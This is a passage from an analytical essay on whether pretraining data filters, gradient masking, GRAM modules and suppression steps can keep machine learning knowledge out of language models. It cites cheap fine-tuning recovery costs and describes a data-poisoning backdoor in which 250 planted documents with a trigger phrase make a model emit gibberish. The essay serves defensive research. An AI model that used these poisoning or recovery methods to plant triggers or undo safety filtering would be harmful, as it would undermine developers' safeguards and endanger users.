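*Deep Ignorance* claims in its summary only that filtering resists fine-tuning. The researchers expect that enough good data would overcome this resistance, and hope that it is strong enough to stop people who have little data. Computing power is not an obstacle. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of these 10,000-step runs takes about 10 hours on a single H200 chip and costs about $50. The papers were much more expensive to assemble, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to build.

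Filtering out machine learning text would provide little of that protection, because arXiv has already sorted the papers on training neural networks and nobody has to pay experts to find them. At the September 2026 rate, arXiv's main machine learning category would gain more papers in five months than the whole collection used in *Deep Ignorance* contains.

Glarou and Jaggi found a document filter much easier to undo. They ranked documents by medical content and removed the top 20%, measured in tokens. Their largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did. Matching a loss on medical papers is probably easier than matching a score on expert questions, which may explain part of the gap between 100,000 tokens and more than 305 million.

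They therefore added a second defence. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one extra step adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the removed medical documents. This raised the number of tokens needed to recover the lost ability to about 2.1 million, twenty times as many as before but still only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. It also harmed the model's ability in biology somewhat more than the filter alone did. If the target were machine learning, the extra steps would make the model worse at predicting documents full of gradients and matrices, so they might well damage its grasp of the same mathematics elsewhere.

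### Removing viruses from protein and DNA models

Biological models allow a cleaner experiment because their training data comes with reliable labels. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings by predicting hidden letters. Developers of open biological models already filter their data. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, leaves out viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and their relatives), and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins.

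Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. They didn't need a topic classifier because public databases record which organism each protein comes from. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8% of the entries. At 650 million weights, this raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161. A filter that removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries, raised it by 0.102. Removing a tiny part of the data was therefore enough to cause much of the increase. The loss on other proteins changed by at most 0.008 at any model size.

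Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The team also had the models rank mutations by their effect on a protein, and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter, but by only 0.071 with viral proteins removed from the training data. For other proteins, the improvement was the same with or without the filter.

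Filtering mostly reduced the models' ability on one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. In the models with 3 billion weights, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in loss among the viral families with enough test sequences. In the mutation test, the correlation fell by 0.34 for retroviruses but by only 0.02 for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses and had less ability to lose on the other families. A developer who tested a machine learning filter with a single average score could be similarly misled, because the average might fall when the model had lost all its knowledge of tokenizers but almost none of its knowledge of optimizers.

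Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored nearly all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at the team's prices. That is less than half a percent of the compute used to train the model, by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Smaller models cost less to restore. Larger models improved more per step but had more lost ability to recover.

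The team also recovered some of the lost ability without any viral data by fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. The model's correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The same fine-tuning improved the unfiltered model too, so a gap of 0.091 remained between the two models. Knowing how to judge mutations in general evidently helped with viruses, and general knowledge of how to fit models might similarly help with neural networks.

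Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested the exclusion in Evo 2 and found that how much ability fine-tuning recovered depended on how closely the test viruses were related to those used for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model on every species in a genus except one, then measured how well it predicted the missing species. After 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one H100, it predicted that species about as well as harmless DNA from its own training data. When they held out a whole genus instead, 1,000 steps gave only a modest improvement for one viral family, and 2,000 steps gave none for another.

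Wei and colleagues argue that Evo 2 had also picked up hidden information about viruses despite the exclusion. The model's predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins correlated at only 0.034 with laboratory results. A weighted sum of its internal activations, fitted to 5,600 labelled mutations, reached 0.159 with no fine-tuning of the model, roughly matching a protein model trained without a filter. But they also ran the procedure on Llama 3.1, an ordinary text model with no training on DNA sequences, and it reached about two thirds of that score. Much of the 0.159 therefore came from the labels rather than from anything Evo 2 had learned in training. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest.

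### What the neighbouring subjects lost

In most of these experiments, filtering did little harm to the models' ability in other subjects. General benchmark scores in *Deep Ignorance* barely changed, and Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics or natural science at their chosen threshold. The *Deep Ignorance* team had not expected to be able to remove so much text with so little harm. Their filters deleted a news story about oil prices because it discussed a new Covid variant, and a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. They concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

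Filtering out a subject may also weaken a model in closely related subjects. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical documents, the loss on correct answers to biology questions rose a quarter to a third as much as the loss on medical ones, while the loss on general questions hardly changed. Chen and colleagues also found that an overly aggressive weapons filter did most of its damage to chemistry and biology. If a machine learning filter similarly damaged a model's knowledge of statistics, a benchmark that averages over dozens of subjects would largely hide it.

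### How machine learning compares

How well the comparison with machine learning holds depends on how separate the subject is from others, whether the developer wants to remove facts or a skill, how much text there is on the subject, and how many other subjects rely on it.

| | Hazardous biology | Viral proteins | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separateness | Distinctive terms, some shared with medicine | Databases label nearly every sequence | Much mathematics shared with statistics and optimization |
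| Facts or skill | Mostly facts | Patterns in sequences | Facts and practical skill |
| Amount of text | 8–9% of documents removed, many by mistake | 0.1–4.8% of entries | About 15% of new arXiv papers |
| Subjects that rely on it | Medicine, ordinary biology | Almost none | Many sciences that analyse data |

Machine learning is harder to separate from other subjects than viral proteins, which are about as separate as a subject can be, or hazardous biology, which has distinctive words like "coronavirus". The species and genus tests on Evo 2 may be the best guide to what a filter for machine learning would do. Training on close relatives restored the model's ability on an excluded species almost at once, but training on more distant relatives did little to restore it on an excluded genus. A filter for machine learning would probably have very uneven effects too, because kernel regression is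 very closely related to attention, whereas nothing in the statistics literature is that close to scheduling a training run across thousands of chips. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* warns that perhaps no method can cleanly separate unwanted abilities from wanted ones when the two overlap heavily.

Earlier researchers filtered out toxic and harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* tested a model of this kind and found it only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and easier to corrupt with examples in the prompt. The paper suggests that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents, and fails for general tendencies that a model can pick up anywhere. The constants in a scaling law are precise knowledge of this kind, but the practical skill of debugging a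 training run fits neither description.

There is little evidence on how filtering affects skills. The *Modular Pretraining* experiments come closest to testing this, because they removed text on cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in the programming language Lisp. As with medicine, filtering had more effect on larger models, the largest of which had 5 billion weights. The researchers suspect that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning how language works, and that only larger ones learn much that is specific to one field. But they measured how well the models predicted text, and did not test whether the models could break into a computer or write a working program.

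The amount of text matters because removing a rare subject does little harm to a model's other abilities. Taking out 0.11% of the protein data, for example, had little effect on what else the models could do. Machine learning is common in a scientific corpus, and some of it is in papers on rainfall, particle physics and drug design that a science-only model is supposed to learn from. A much smaller share of chemistry or astronomy depends on viral proteins.

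### What a machine learning filter might achieve

The results are encouraging for a developer with a narrow aim. Knowledge specific to building large models has its own vocabulary and consists largely of precise facts and recipes, like the material that the *Deep Ignorance* filters removed. A strict filter should therefore lower a model's unaided recall of tokenizer sizes, learning-rate schedules and scaling constants by at least as much as the biology filters did. The gap would probably widen in larger models, as it did for viral proteins and for the subjects in *Modular Pretraining*. Knowledge that could help a model deceive its overseers is a similar case. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out AI research papers that describe effective strategies for deception, sabotage or cheating on rewards, which is close to Beren's proposal.

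Filtering looks much less promising if the aim is to stop a model from helping with AI research. It would have to remove a skill that depends on subjects the developer wants to keep, and most tests so far have measured recall or prediction. A user could recover much of what the filter removed by pasting in a few good papers. If the model's weights are open, a user could also fine-tune it at little cost, and the text is free.

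Model size adds another uncertainty. The filtered language models in these experiments had at most 6.9 billion weights, and *Deep Ignorance* stopped training its models at about 50% on the full set of WMDP-Bio questions. Such models mostly rely on facts that were in their training data. Filtering out machine learning text removes more specific knowledge from a more capable model, but that model can also do more with the statistics and optimization that remain. None of these experiments tested whether that would make up for the missing text.

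## What happens when some machine learning text gets past the filter?

A model can learn a lot from a small amount of missed text, especially if the text connects the filtered subject to one the model already knows. In the example of a 500-billion-token science corpus, a filter with 98% recall missed 0.4 billion tokens of machine learning text, less than a thousandth of the text left in the corpus. But language models have learned some of a foreign language from a smaller share. Some newer training methods limit what a model keeps from missed text, but researchers have tested them only on subjects that are easier to separate than machine learning and statistics.

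### French from English web pages

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of web pages after removing non-English pages. A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining text, or one part in 4,000. Some of the French came with a translation, as in an English article that quoted a Canadian politician in French and then translated the quote.

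To test translation, they gave GPT-2 a few English sentences paired with French ones, followed by a new sentence to translate. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. From French to English, GPT-2 scored 11.5. That beat several systems designed to learn translation without paired examples, even though those systems typically had about 500 times as much French to learn from. The best such system, however, scored 33.5. From English to French, GPT-2 scored only 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent.

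Radford and colleagues credit the better score to GPT-2's strength in English. The model had to recognise French but could write its answer in English. A science-only model would have a similar advantage with machine learning, because it would already have learned the statistics and optimization that most machine learning papers build on.

GPT-2 was not unusual. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) found between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages in each of six supposedly English collections. One of them, C4, had already been through a classifier meant to exclude such text. T5 was trained on C4, and no single foreign language made up more than 0.05% of its training data. Even so, T5 was better at labelling nouns and verbs in German and Portuguese than a model deliberately trained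 on many languages.

Labelling nouns and verbs is a fairly shallow skill, and some of it carries over from English. But RoBERTa, another model in the study, was more accurate in languages with more text in its training data, so the stray text evidently helped. Blevins and Zettlemoyer doubt that anyone can remove all foreign text from a large web corpus. A classifier can also tell German from English much more easily than it can tell machine learning from statistics.

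### Some missed pages teach much more than others

The kind of text that gets through can matter more than the amount. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.35 billion weights on equal amounts of English and one other language, then trained more models without the documents that mixed the two. These documents made up only about 2% of the corpus, but removing them cut the average translation score from 22.3 BLEU to 9.8.

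About 14% of the removed documents, such as dictionaries, theses with two abstracts and holiday rental listings, contained the same text in both languages. Putting only these documents back raised the score to 20.2. Another 72% mixed the languages without translating, as people do in forum threads, and putting only that group back raised the score to just 12.4. The smaller group, about 0.3% of the corpus, therefore restored most of what the models had lost.

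Some pages translate between the vocabularies of machine learning and statistics. In his FAQ, Sarle tells statisticians that a "feature" is a covariate, and other pages explain that weight decay is ridge regression or that kriging is Gaussian process regression. For a model that knows the mathematics under its statistical names, a few hundred such pages could be more useful than a much larger set of experimental results. They would also be unusually hard to catch, since they contain about as much statistics as machine learning and a classifier would probably give many of them middling scores. A developer who checks what the filter missed should look for these pages first.

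A model could not learn everything from a glossary. For example, it could not learn how to keep thousands of chips busy, because most of that knowledge has no corresponding statistical term.

### 250 planted documents

A more extreme result comes from computer security. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many harmful documents an attacker must add to a corpus to change a model's behaviour. Each planted document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

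They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. At every model size, 250 planted documents were enough for the attack to work, while 100 were too few. In the largest corpus, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. The success of a second attack, which made a model switch from English to German, also depended on the number of planted documents the model had trained on rather than their share of the data.

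The 0.4 billion tokens of missed text in the example are nearly a thousand times as many as those 420,000, but missed text probably has less effect than this comparison suggests. All 250 documents taught one simple association, with a trigger the researchers had made up, so no other text in the corpus contradicted it. Missed machine learning papers would cover hundreds of topics, often with only a few pages on each. Writing gibberish is also about the easiest thing a model can learn to do, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour would take more documents.

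Experiments with planted documents are a better guide to how models learn isolated facts than to how they learn skills. One such fact is the rule of thumb that a language model should be trained on about twenty tokens for each weight, which the experiments themselves used to set the sizes of their corpora. Many papers state this rule in nearly the same words, so if a few hundred of them got past a filter, a model could well learn it. Diagnosing a failed training run is much less like a planted phrase, and learning to do it would presumably take more varied text.

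The effect can also fade. With further training on clean text, the German-switching attack slowly became less reliable. Missed papers would be spread throughout the corpus, however, so training would keep reinforcing what a model learned from them.

### Do larger models make a filter weaker or stronger?

Shilov and colleagues conclude that if the number of planted documents needed stays about the same as models grow, a larger model needs a more accurate classifier for the same protection. A filter with a fixed recall also misses more text in a larger corpus. At 98% recall, it would miss 4 billion tokens of machine learning text in a corpus ten times the size of the one in the example.

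Filtering had more effect on larger models in both Rathi and Radford's medical experiments and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The second paper measures the effect with a compute ratio, the share of its training run that the unfiltered model needed to match the filtered model's loss. A ratio of 0.6 means that the unfiltered model reached that loss after 60% of its training. As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the ratio fell for the removed subjects and stayed close to 1 for general text.

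Both findings can hold because the compute ratio compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. In an invented example, a small model scores 30% on a machine learning exam without a filter and 28% with one, while a large model scores 80% and 45%. The filter lowers the small model's score by 2 points and the large model's by 35, so its effect grows with size. But the large filtered model still does much better than either small one, and some of its lead could come from learning more from each page the filter missed. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* confirms that its larger models were better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein models also kept improving on viruses as they grew, though less than the unfiltered ones.

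Souly and colleagues measured only whether each model had learned from the planted documents to write gibberish after a made-up phrase. They did not compare the models with one trained on an unfiltered corpus, because such a corpus would not have taught this behavior.

*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023), a study of how Google's PaLM learned to translate, found that removing translated sentence pairs from the training data mattered less for larger models. Only 0.34% of PaLM's training passages contained a translated sentence, but that amounted to over 30 million sentence pairs. When the researchers trained smaller versions of PaLM without the pairs they had detected, a model with 1 billion weights lost 7.4 BLEU points translating into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, while a model with 8 billion weights lost only about 2 to 3 points.

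Briakou and colleagues removed only translated sentences and left a lot of ordinary French and German in the corpus, so the larger model may have been better at working out how the languages correspond. Removing machine learning while keeping statistics looks more like this experiment than like removing viruses from a protein database, so a developer can't assume that the favourable trend for medicine and virology would continue for machine learning. Someone who wants to limit a model's help with AI research should look at how much the filtered model can do, as well as how far it falls behind an unfiltered one.

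### Influential text about something else

Topic filters rely on the assumption that a model learns an ability from text about the same subject. In their forum post on filtering fine-tuning data, Rosser and Lee show that this assumption can fail badly for behaviour. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 25,000 documents. They then chose seven of the fine-tuned model's habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, and tried to find the documents responsible.

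They ranked the documents in several ways. One method used another language model to rate each document's likely effect. Others compared the model's activations on a document with its activations when it showed the habit. The method that needed the most compute used gradients to estimate how much each document had changed the model's answers. For each ranking, they deleted the top documents and repeated the fine-tuning.

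Even deleting the top 25% of documents did little better than deleting the same number at random, except on the habit of refusing harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", so a cut of that size was large enough to include all of them. In another test, removing all the bold formatting from the documents did not change how often the model used bold. Fine-tuning only on coding problems also produced a model that leaned liberal and tended to present both sides of an argument.

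The methods did work when the cause was known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 documents of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, and a model trained on the mix gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. The language model that read the documents caught 97% of the bad ones, and deleting the documents it flagged brought the rate to zero. The gradient method caught 71% and lowered the rate only to 12.2%, while an activation method caught slightly fewer but lowered it to 6.1%. As with the translated documents, it mattered which bad documents were left.

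Their preferred explanation is that the model had already learned these habits before the experiment, as part of a general picture of how an assistant talks, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant-style text brought them out. If so, the result has limited bearing on knowledge of machine learning. Training on coding problems can bring out a habit the model already has, but it can't teach the model facts that the problems don't contain, such as the constants in a scaling law.

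General research skills, such as isolating a fault or checking whether a result was a fluke, are harder to filter out because papers in every science teach them. The OLMo results give little reason to expect that a model learns these skills from a small set of documents.

### Text written by models that know machine learning

Another route is text with no visible trace of the removed subject. In subliminal learning, one language model (the teacher) has a trait and writes text about something unrelated, and a second model (the student) picks up the trait by training on that text. In the original experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, even though the lists never mentioned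 them.

This could matter because scientists now write some of their papers with help from language models, nearly all of which have learned a lot about machine learning. A science corpus might therefore contain millions of pages written with help from potential teacher models. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), standard checks of the training text would not catch the signal.

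Researchers disagree about when the effect occurs. Cloud and colleagues did not find it between models that started from different random weights, which suggested that a teacher could affect only models closely related to it. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found the effect without LoRA, and between models that differed in their starting weights, training text, size or design. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent between copies of the same model, but can cross to other models if the teacher's text covers a broad range of subjects. Scientific papers would cover such a range.

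Still, these experiments tested preferences and similar biases, which take very little information to pass on. They don't suggest that a list of numbers could teach a student how to design a tokenizer. The students also trained on text from a single teacher with a single exaggerated trait, whereas a science corpus would mix text from many models and people. This kind of transfer seems more relevant to Beren's fear of unintended goals than to machine learning knowledge. A larger problem for knowledge is probably that a language model asked to explain regression may mention neural networks in passing, and a document filter may let the page through.

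### Giving the subject its own weights

A filter can only delete a document or keep it. Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking, which trains the model on the unwanted text but is designed to confine what it learns from that text to a small set of weights. The developer deletes those weights after training.

The method sorts text into three groups, according to how confident the classifier is.

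| Text | Weights the model uses to predict it | Weights that training adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly in the target domain | All | Only the dedicated weights |
| Clearly in the retained domains | All except the dedicated weights | All except the dedicated weights |
| Uncertain | All | All |

The first row keeps the subject out of the general weights. The second trains the general weights to work without the dedicated ones, so that deleting the dedicated weights does little harm. Text on the subject that the filter missed falls in the third row, where it could in principle change any weight. But by then the dedicated weights are already good at predicting the subject. The team's measurements showed that the missed text mainly changed the dedicated weights, so deleting them removed much of what the model had learned from that text.

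To measure how much stayed behind, they trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled to imitate a classifier's misses. They also trained ordinary models on all the English plus varying amounts of Spanish, which showed how much Spanish it takes to reach a given loss. The leakage ratio is

$$\frac{\text{Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss}}{\text{Spanish tokens missed}}.$$

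In one run, the classifier missed a fifth of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, which is a leakage ratio of about 0.007. The ratio stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models.

Plain filtering has a leakage ratio of 1 by definition. A filtered model is an ordinary model trained on the retained text and whatever the filter missed, so the top and bottom of the fraction are equal. A ratio of 1 means that the model learns as much from each missed page as it would have without a filter. It doesn't mean the filter has failed, since a filter that misses only ten pages also has a ratio of 1. At a ratio of 0.007, a model would learn only as much from the 0.4 billion missed tokens in the science corpus as it normally would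 from about 2.7 million.

That figure is almost certainly too optimistic for machine learning. Spanish and English stories share few words, so the model could easily route unlabelled Spanish to the right weights. The researchers also chose the unlabelled stories at random, so they looked just like the labelled ones. A real classifier would tend to miss the machine learning papers that least resemble the ones it catches.

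Their Wikipedia experiment is more realistic, because the labels came from an existing classifier that made mistakes. They trained models with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens, of which biology articles made up 3.7%. The weak filter deleted only biology, while the strict filter also deleted neighbouring subjects. The strict filter raised the loss on biology more, but it harmed performance on the neighbouring subjects so much that the weak filter offered the better trade-off between removing knowledge of biology and keeping knowledge of those subjects.

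Selective gradient masking raised the loss on biology more than either filter did, while its loss on neighbouring subjects fell between theirs. It also slightly raised the loss on general subjects, equivalent to wasting about 5% of the training compute. The two filtered models had a slightly lower general loss than the unfiltered model, because the training time saved on biology was used for other text.

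The team then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. This took 92 million tokens of biology for selective gradient masking and for the strict filter, and 85 million for the weak filter. Glarou and Jaggi needed only about 100,000 tokens to undo a medical filter on a larger model. They searched for the learning rate that restored medicine fastest, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is large enough that a recovery figure from one experiment is a poor guide to results in another.

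The uncertain group may be the most useful feature of this method for machine learning. A developer wouldn't have to decide whether a paper on kernel ridge regression belongs to machine learning or statistics, and could let the model train on it normally. The dedicated weights would probably absorb much of what the model learned about tokenizers and training schedules, since those topics have their own vocabulary. They would be much less likely to absorb a proof that a new optimizer converges faster. Training on ordinary optimization papers would already have taught the general weights to handle such proofs, and whatever the new proof added would stay there too. The method could therefore preserve the model's knowledge of statistics fairly well but fail to isolate the part of machine learning that most resembles statistics.

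### Modules that a developer can switch off

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* extends this idea to several subjects at once with GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). GRAM adds modules, which are small groups of artificial neurons, to every layer of the model, with one module for each restricted subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both its core network and the virology module. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only some of the time, about half in the main experiment. On general text, training adjusts the core, occasionally with a random module switched on so that the core learns to work with or without one.

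The main experiment trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject about as well as filtering did, in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. After a single training run, a developer can switch the four modules on and off in 16 combinations, whereas filtering would require 16 runs.

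When every document had a correct label, GRAM mainly achieved the result of filtering with fewer resources. When the team hid half of the labels, it did better than filtering. The filtered models trained on the unlabelled documents as if they were general text, and their average compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85, meaning that half of the restricted text was enough to match 85% of the unfiltered training run. GRAM's ratio was clearly better at 0.60, presumably because its modules had absorbed much of the unlabelled text, but this was still far from complete removal.

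*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* lists as an open question what would happen if the missing labels weren't random. Missing labels on machine learning text almost certainly wouldn't be random, and unlabelled papers on stochastic optimization would mostly teach the core.

GRAM would still solve a practical problem that filtering can't. A biologist who trains large models on protein sequences needs some of the knowledge that a developer would like to keep from everyone else. If a module held the knowledge of how to build large models, the developer could leave it on for that biologist and delete it before releasing the weights to the public. Including the shared mathematics in the module would make little sense, because the core would learn it from statistics papers.

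The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* suggests removable modules for subjects closer to Beren's aim, including the methods used to train the AI, the tests it will face and how people oversee it. Routing these subjects may not require a careful classifier. The post cites an experiment that routed only 20 virology-related tokens, such as "COVID" and "RNA". Deleting the part of the model dedicated to these tokens raised the loss by 0.182 on virology text but by only 0.032 on general text, and the effect extended to words outside the list. Routing terms like "tokenizer" and "learning-rate warmup" might work the same way.

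One reader of the post argued that a leading AI company would probably reject routing because it sacrifices some general performance, and that routing with incomplete labels still looked weaker than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Another expected much of the unwanted knowledge to spread into the rest of the network anyway. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

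### Training against the subject

DETER, the method that Glarou and Jaggi added to their medical filter, tries to make missed or restored knowledge harder to learn. In its simplest form, the suppression step after every 50 ordinary ones reverses the usual direction of gradient descent:

$$\theta \to \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L_{\text{target}}$ is the loss on removed medical documents, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ sets the strength. The plus sign makes the loss go up.

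The table shows how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model back to the unfiltered model's loss.

| Weights in the model | Filter alone | Filter with DETER | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

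The benefit grew with size, while the filter alone became slightly easier to undo. The suppression steps drew on the most medical 5% of the corpus, but the models also got worse at medical papers and exam questions from other sources. DETER therefore has some chance of counteracting text that the classifier missed.

That broad effect is also the main danger for statistics. In the largest model, DETER raised the loss on medical exam answers by 4.09, compared with 1.27 for the filter alone. For biology the figures were 0.59 and 0.44, so most of the extra damage stayed within medicine. But the damage depended heavily on how the optimizer was set up. Optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, and DETER normally keeps separate averages for the ordinary steps and the suppression steps. When Glarou and Jaggi used one set for both in a small model, the loss on biology papers rose by 25.6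 instead of 0.57. Shared averages also did extra damage in medicine, but most of that vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

Labelling mistakes do more harm with DETER than with an ordinary filter. If a filter deletes a regression textbook by mistake, the model loses one source of statistics but can still learn from others. If the textbook also ends up among the suppression documents, training makes the model worse at regression. A developer could reduce this risk by suppressing only the most distinctive text, such as tokenizer studies and manuals for distributed training, and leaving anything with a convergence proof out of the suppression set. This might make knowledge specific to building large models harder to restore, but it would do little about the optimizer papers that a topic filter misses.

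Even the 20-fold increase leaves recovery cheap, since 2.09 million tokens amount to only about 200 papers of 10,000 tokens each.

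## Could a model work out machine learning from the mathematics that stays in?

If a filter removed every page about machine learning and nothing else, a capable model could probably still work out much of the subject's mathematics, because it follows from calculus and statistics that stay in the corpus. The model would have much more trouble working out how to build large models, because people learned most of that by running experiments. Working out removed material in this way is called reconstruction, to distinguish it from leakage, in which the model learns from text the filter missed. No published experiment has tested reconstruction on machine learning, so the evidence comes from models that had to reinvent classic algorithms or connect facts scattered across their training data.

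Only part of machine learning follows from the calculus, probability and programming in a science corpus. This weakens the argument that even a perfect filter would fail because a model that is good at mathematics could derive the methods itself. A model's chances of working out a method depend on how many new ideas it needs and how easily it can check each one.

### What follows by deduction

Backpropagation takes only one idea beyond undergraduate mathematics. Take a network of 10 layers with 1,000 units each. Near any given input, layer $i$ behaves like a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of derivatives, $J_i$. Let the row vector $g$ hold the derivatives of the loss with respect to the last layer's outputs. The chain rule then gives the derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's inputs as

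$$g\,J_{10}\,J_9 \cdots J_1.$$

Where the brackets go in a matrix product doesn't change the result, but it does change the number of multiplications needed. Starting from the right means multiplying large matrices together nine times, which takes about 9 billion multiplications in total. Starting from the left means multiplying a vector by a matrix ten times, which takes 10 million. This second order is the backward pass of backpropagation, and the vectors computed along the way also give the derivatives for each layer's weights. A model that knows the chain rule only has to work out which order takes fewer multiplications, as people in several fields did independently.

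The penalty behind weight decay is just as easy to derive. Suppose a statistician has measurements $y = Xw$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and expects each parameter in $w$ to lie near zero, with variance $\tau^2$. If both follow bell curves, the most probable parameters given the data are those that minimize

$$\frac{\|Xw-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ turns this into ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. The penalty should therefore be larger when the data are noisier, a conclusion that requires no experiment.

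AI systems can now help with far harder derivations. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture while they were writing the paper. Mathematicians had failed to settle the conjecture since it was posed in 1939. It held that a map built from polynomials has an inverse also built from polynomials if the determinant of the map's matrix of derivatives is a nonzero constant. Backpropagation involves the same kind of matrix and is a much easier problem.

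Two things make the comparison less worrying for a developer. Mathematicians had already stated the conjecture precisely and written a great deal about it, whereas a filtered model would have read nothing about neural networks. A proposed counterexample is also easier to check than most claims about how to train a large model, because checking it only requires working out the determinant and then finding two inputs that give the same output.

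### What people learned by experiment

The computer scientists Kalai and Vempala divide facts into systematic ones, which follow from rules, and arbitrary ones, which someone has to observe. Uzunoglu and colleagues give examples of each: anyone can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, but no rule implies that *The Shining* came out in 1977. They place scientific discoveries in between, because existing evidence makes them plausible without settling whether they are true. Much of the knowledge about building large models also falls in between. Someone might infer from theory that raising the learning rate gradually at the start of a run would help, but they couldn't derive the number of steps from it.

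Their framework puts a number on the difficulty. If a model's untested ideas have an average chance $\gamma$ of being right, it can expect to produce

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

correct ideas for each wrong one. At $\gamma = 0.05$, that is one correct idea for every 19 wrong ones. Better reasoning raises $\gamma$, but it takes a trial to show which of the twenty is correct.

Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained models to propose new materials and changes to DNA. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. This benefit could carry over from one science to another if the training data also included examples from the target science, but a perfect filter would leave no examples from machine learning.

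Scaling laws contain both kinds of knowledge. Training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about $C = 6ND$ arithmetic operations. For a fixed $C$, setting the derivative of the loss formula given earlier to zero gives the best model size:

$$N = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}} \left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}.$$

A good mathematics student could derive this, but couldn't get $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from calculus. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated that the best $N$ grows roughly as $C^{0.73}$. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put it closer to $C^{0.5}$. With a thousand times more compute, the best model would have about 155 times as many weights by the earlier estimate and about 32 times as many by the later one. Both teams knew the same mathematics but got different answers because they had run different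 experiments.

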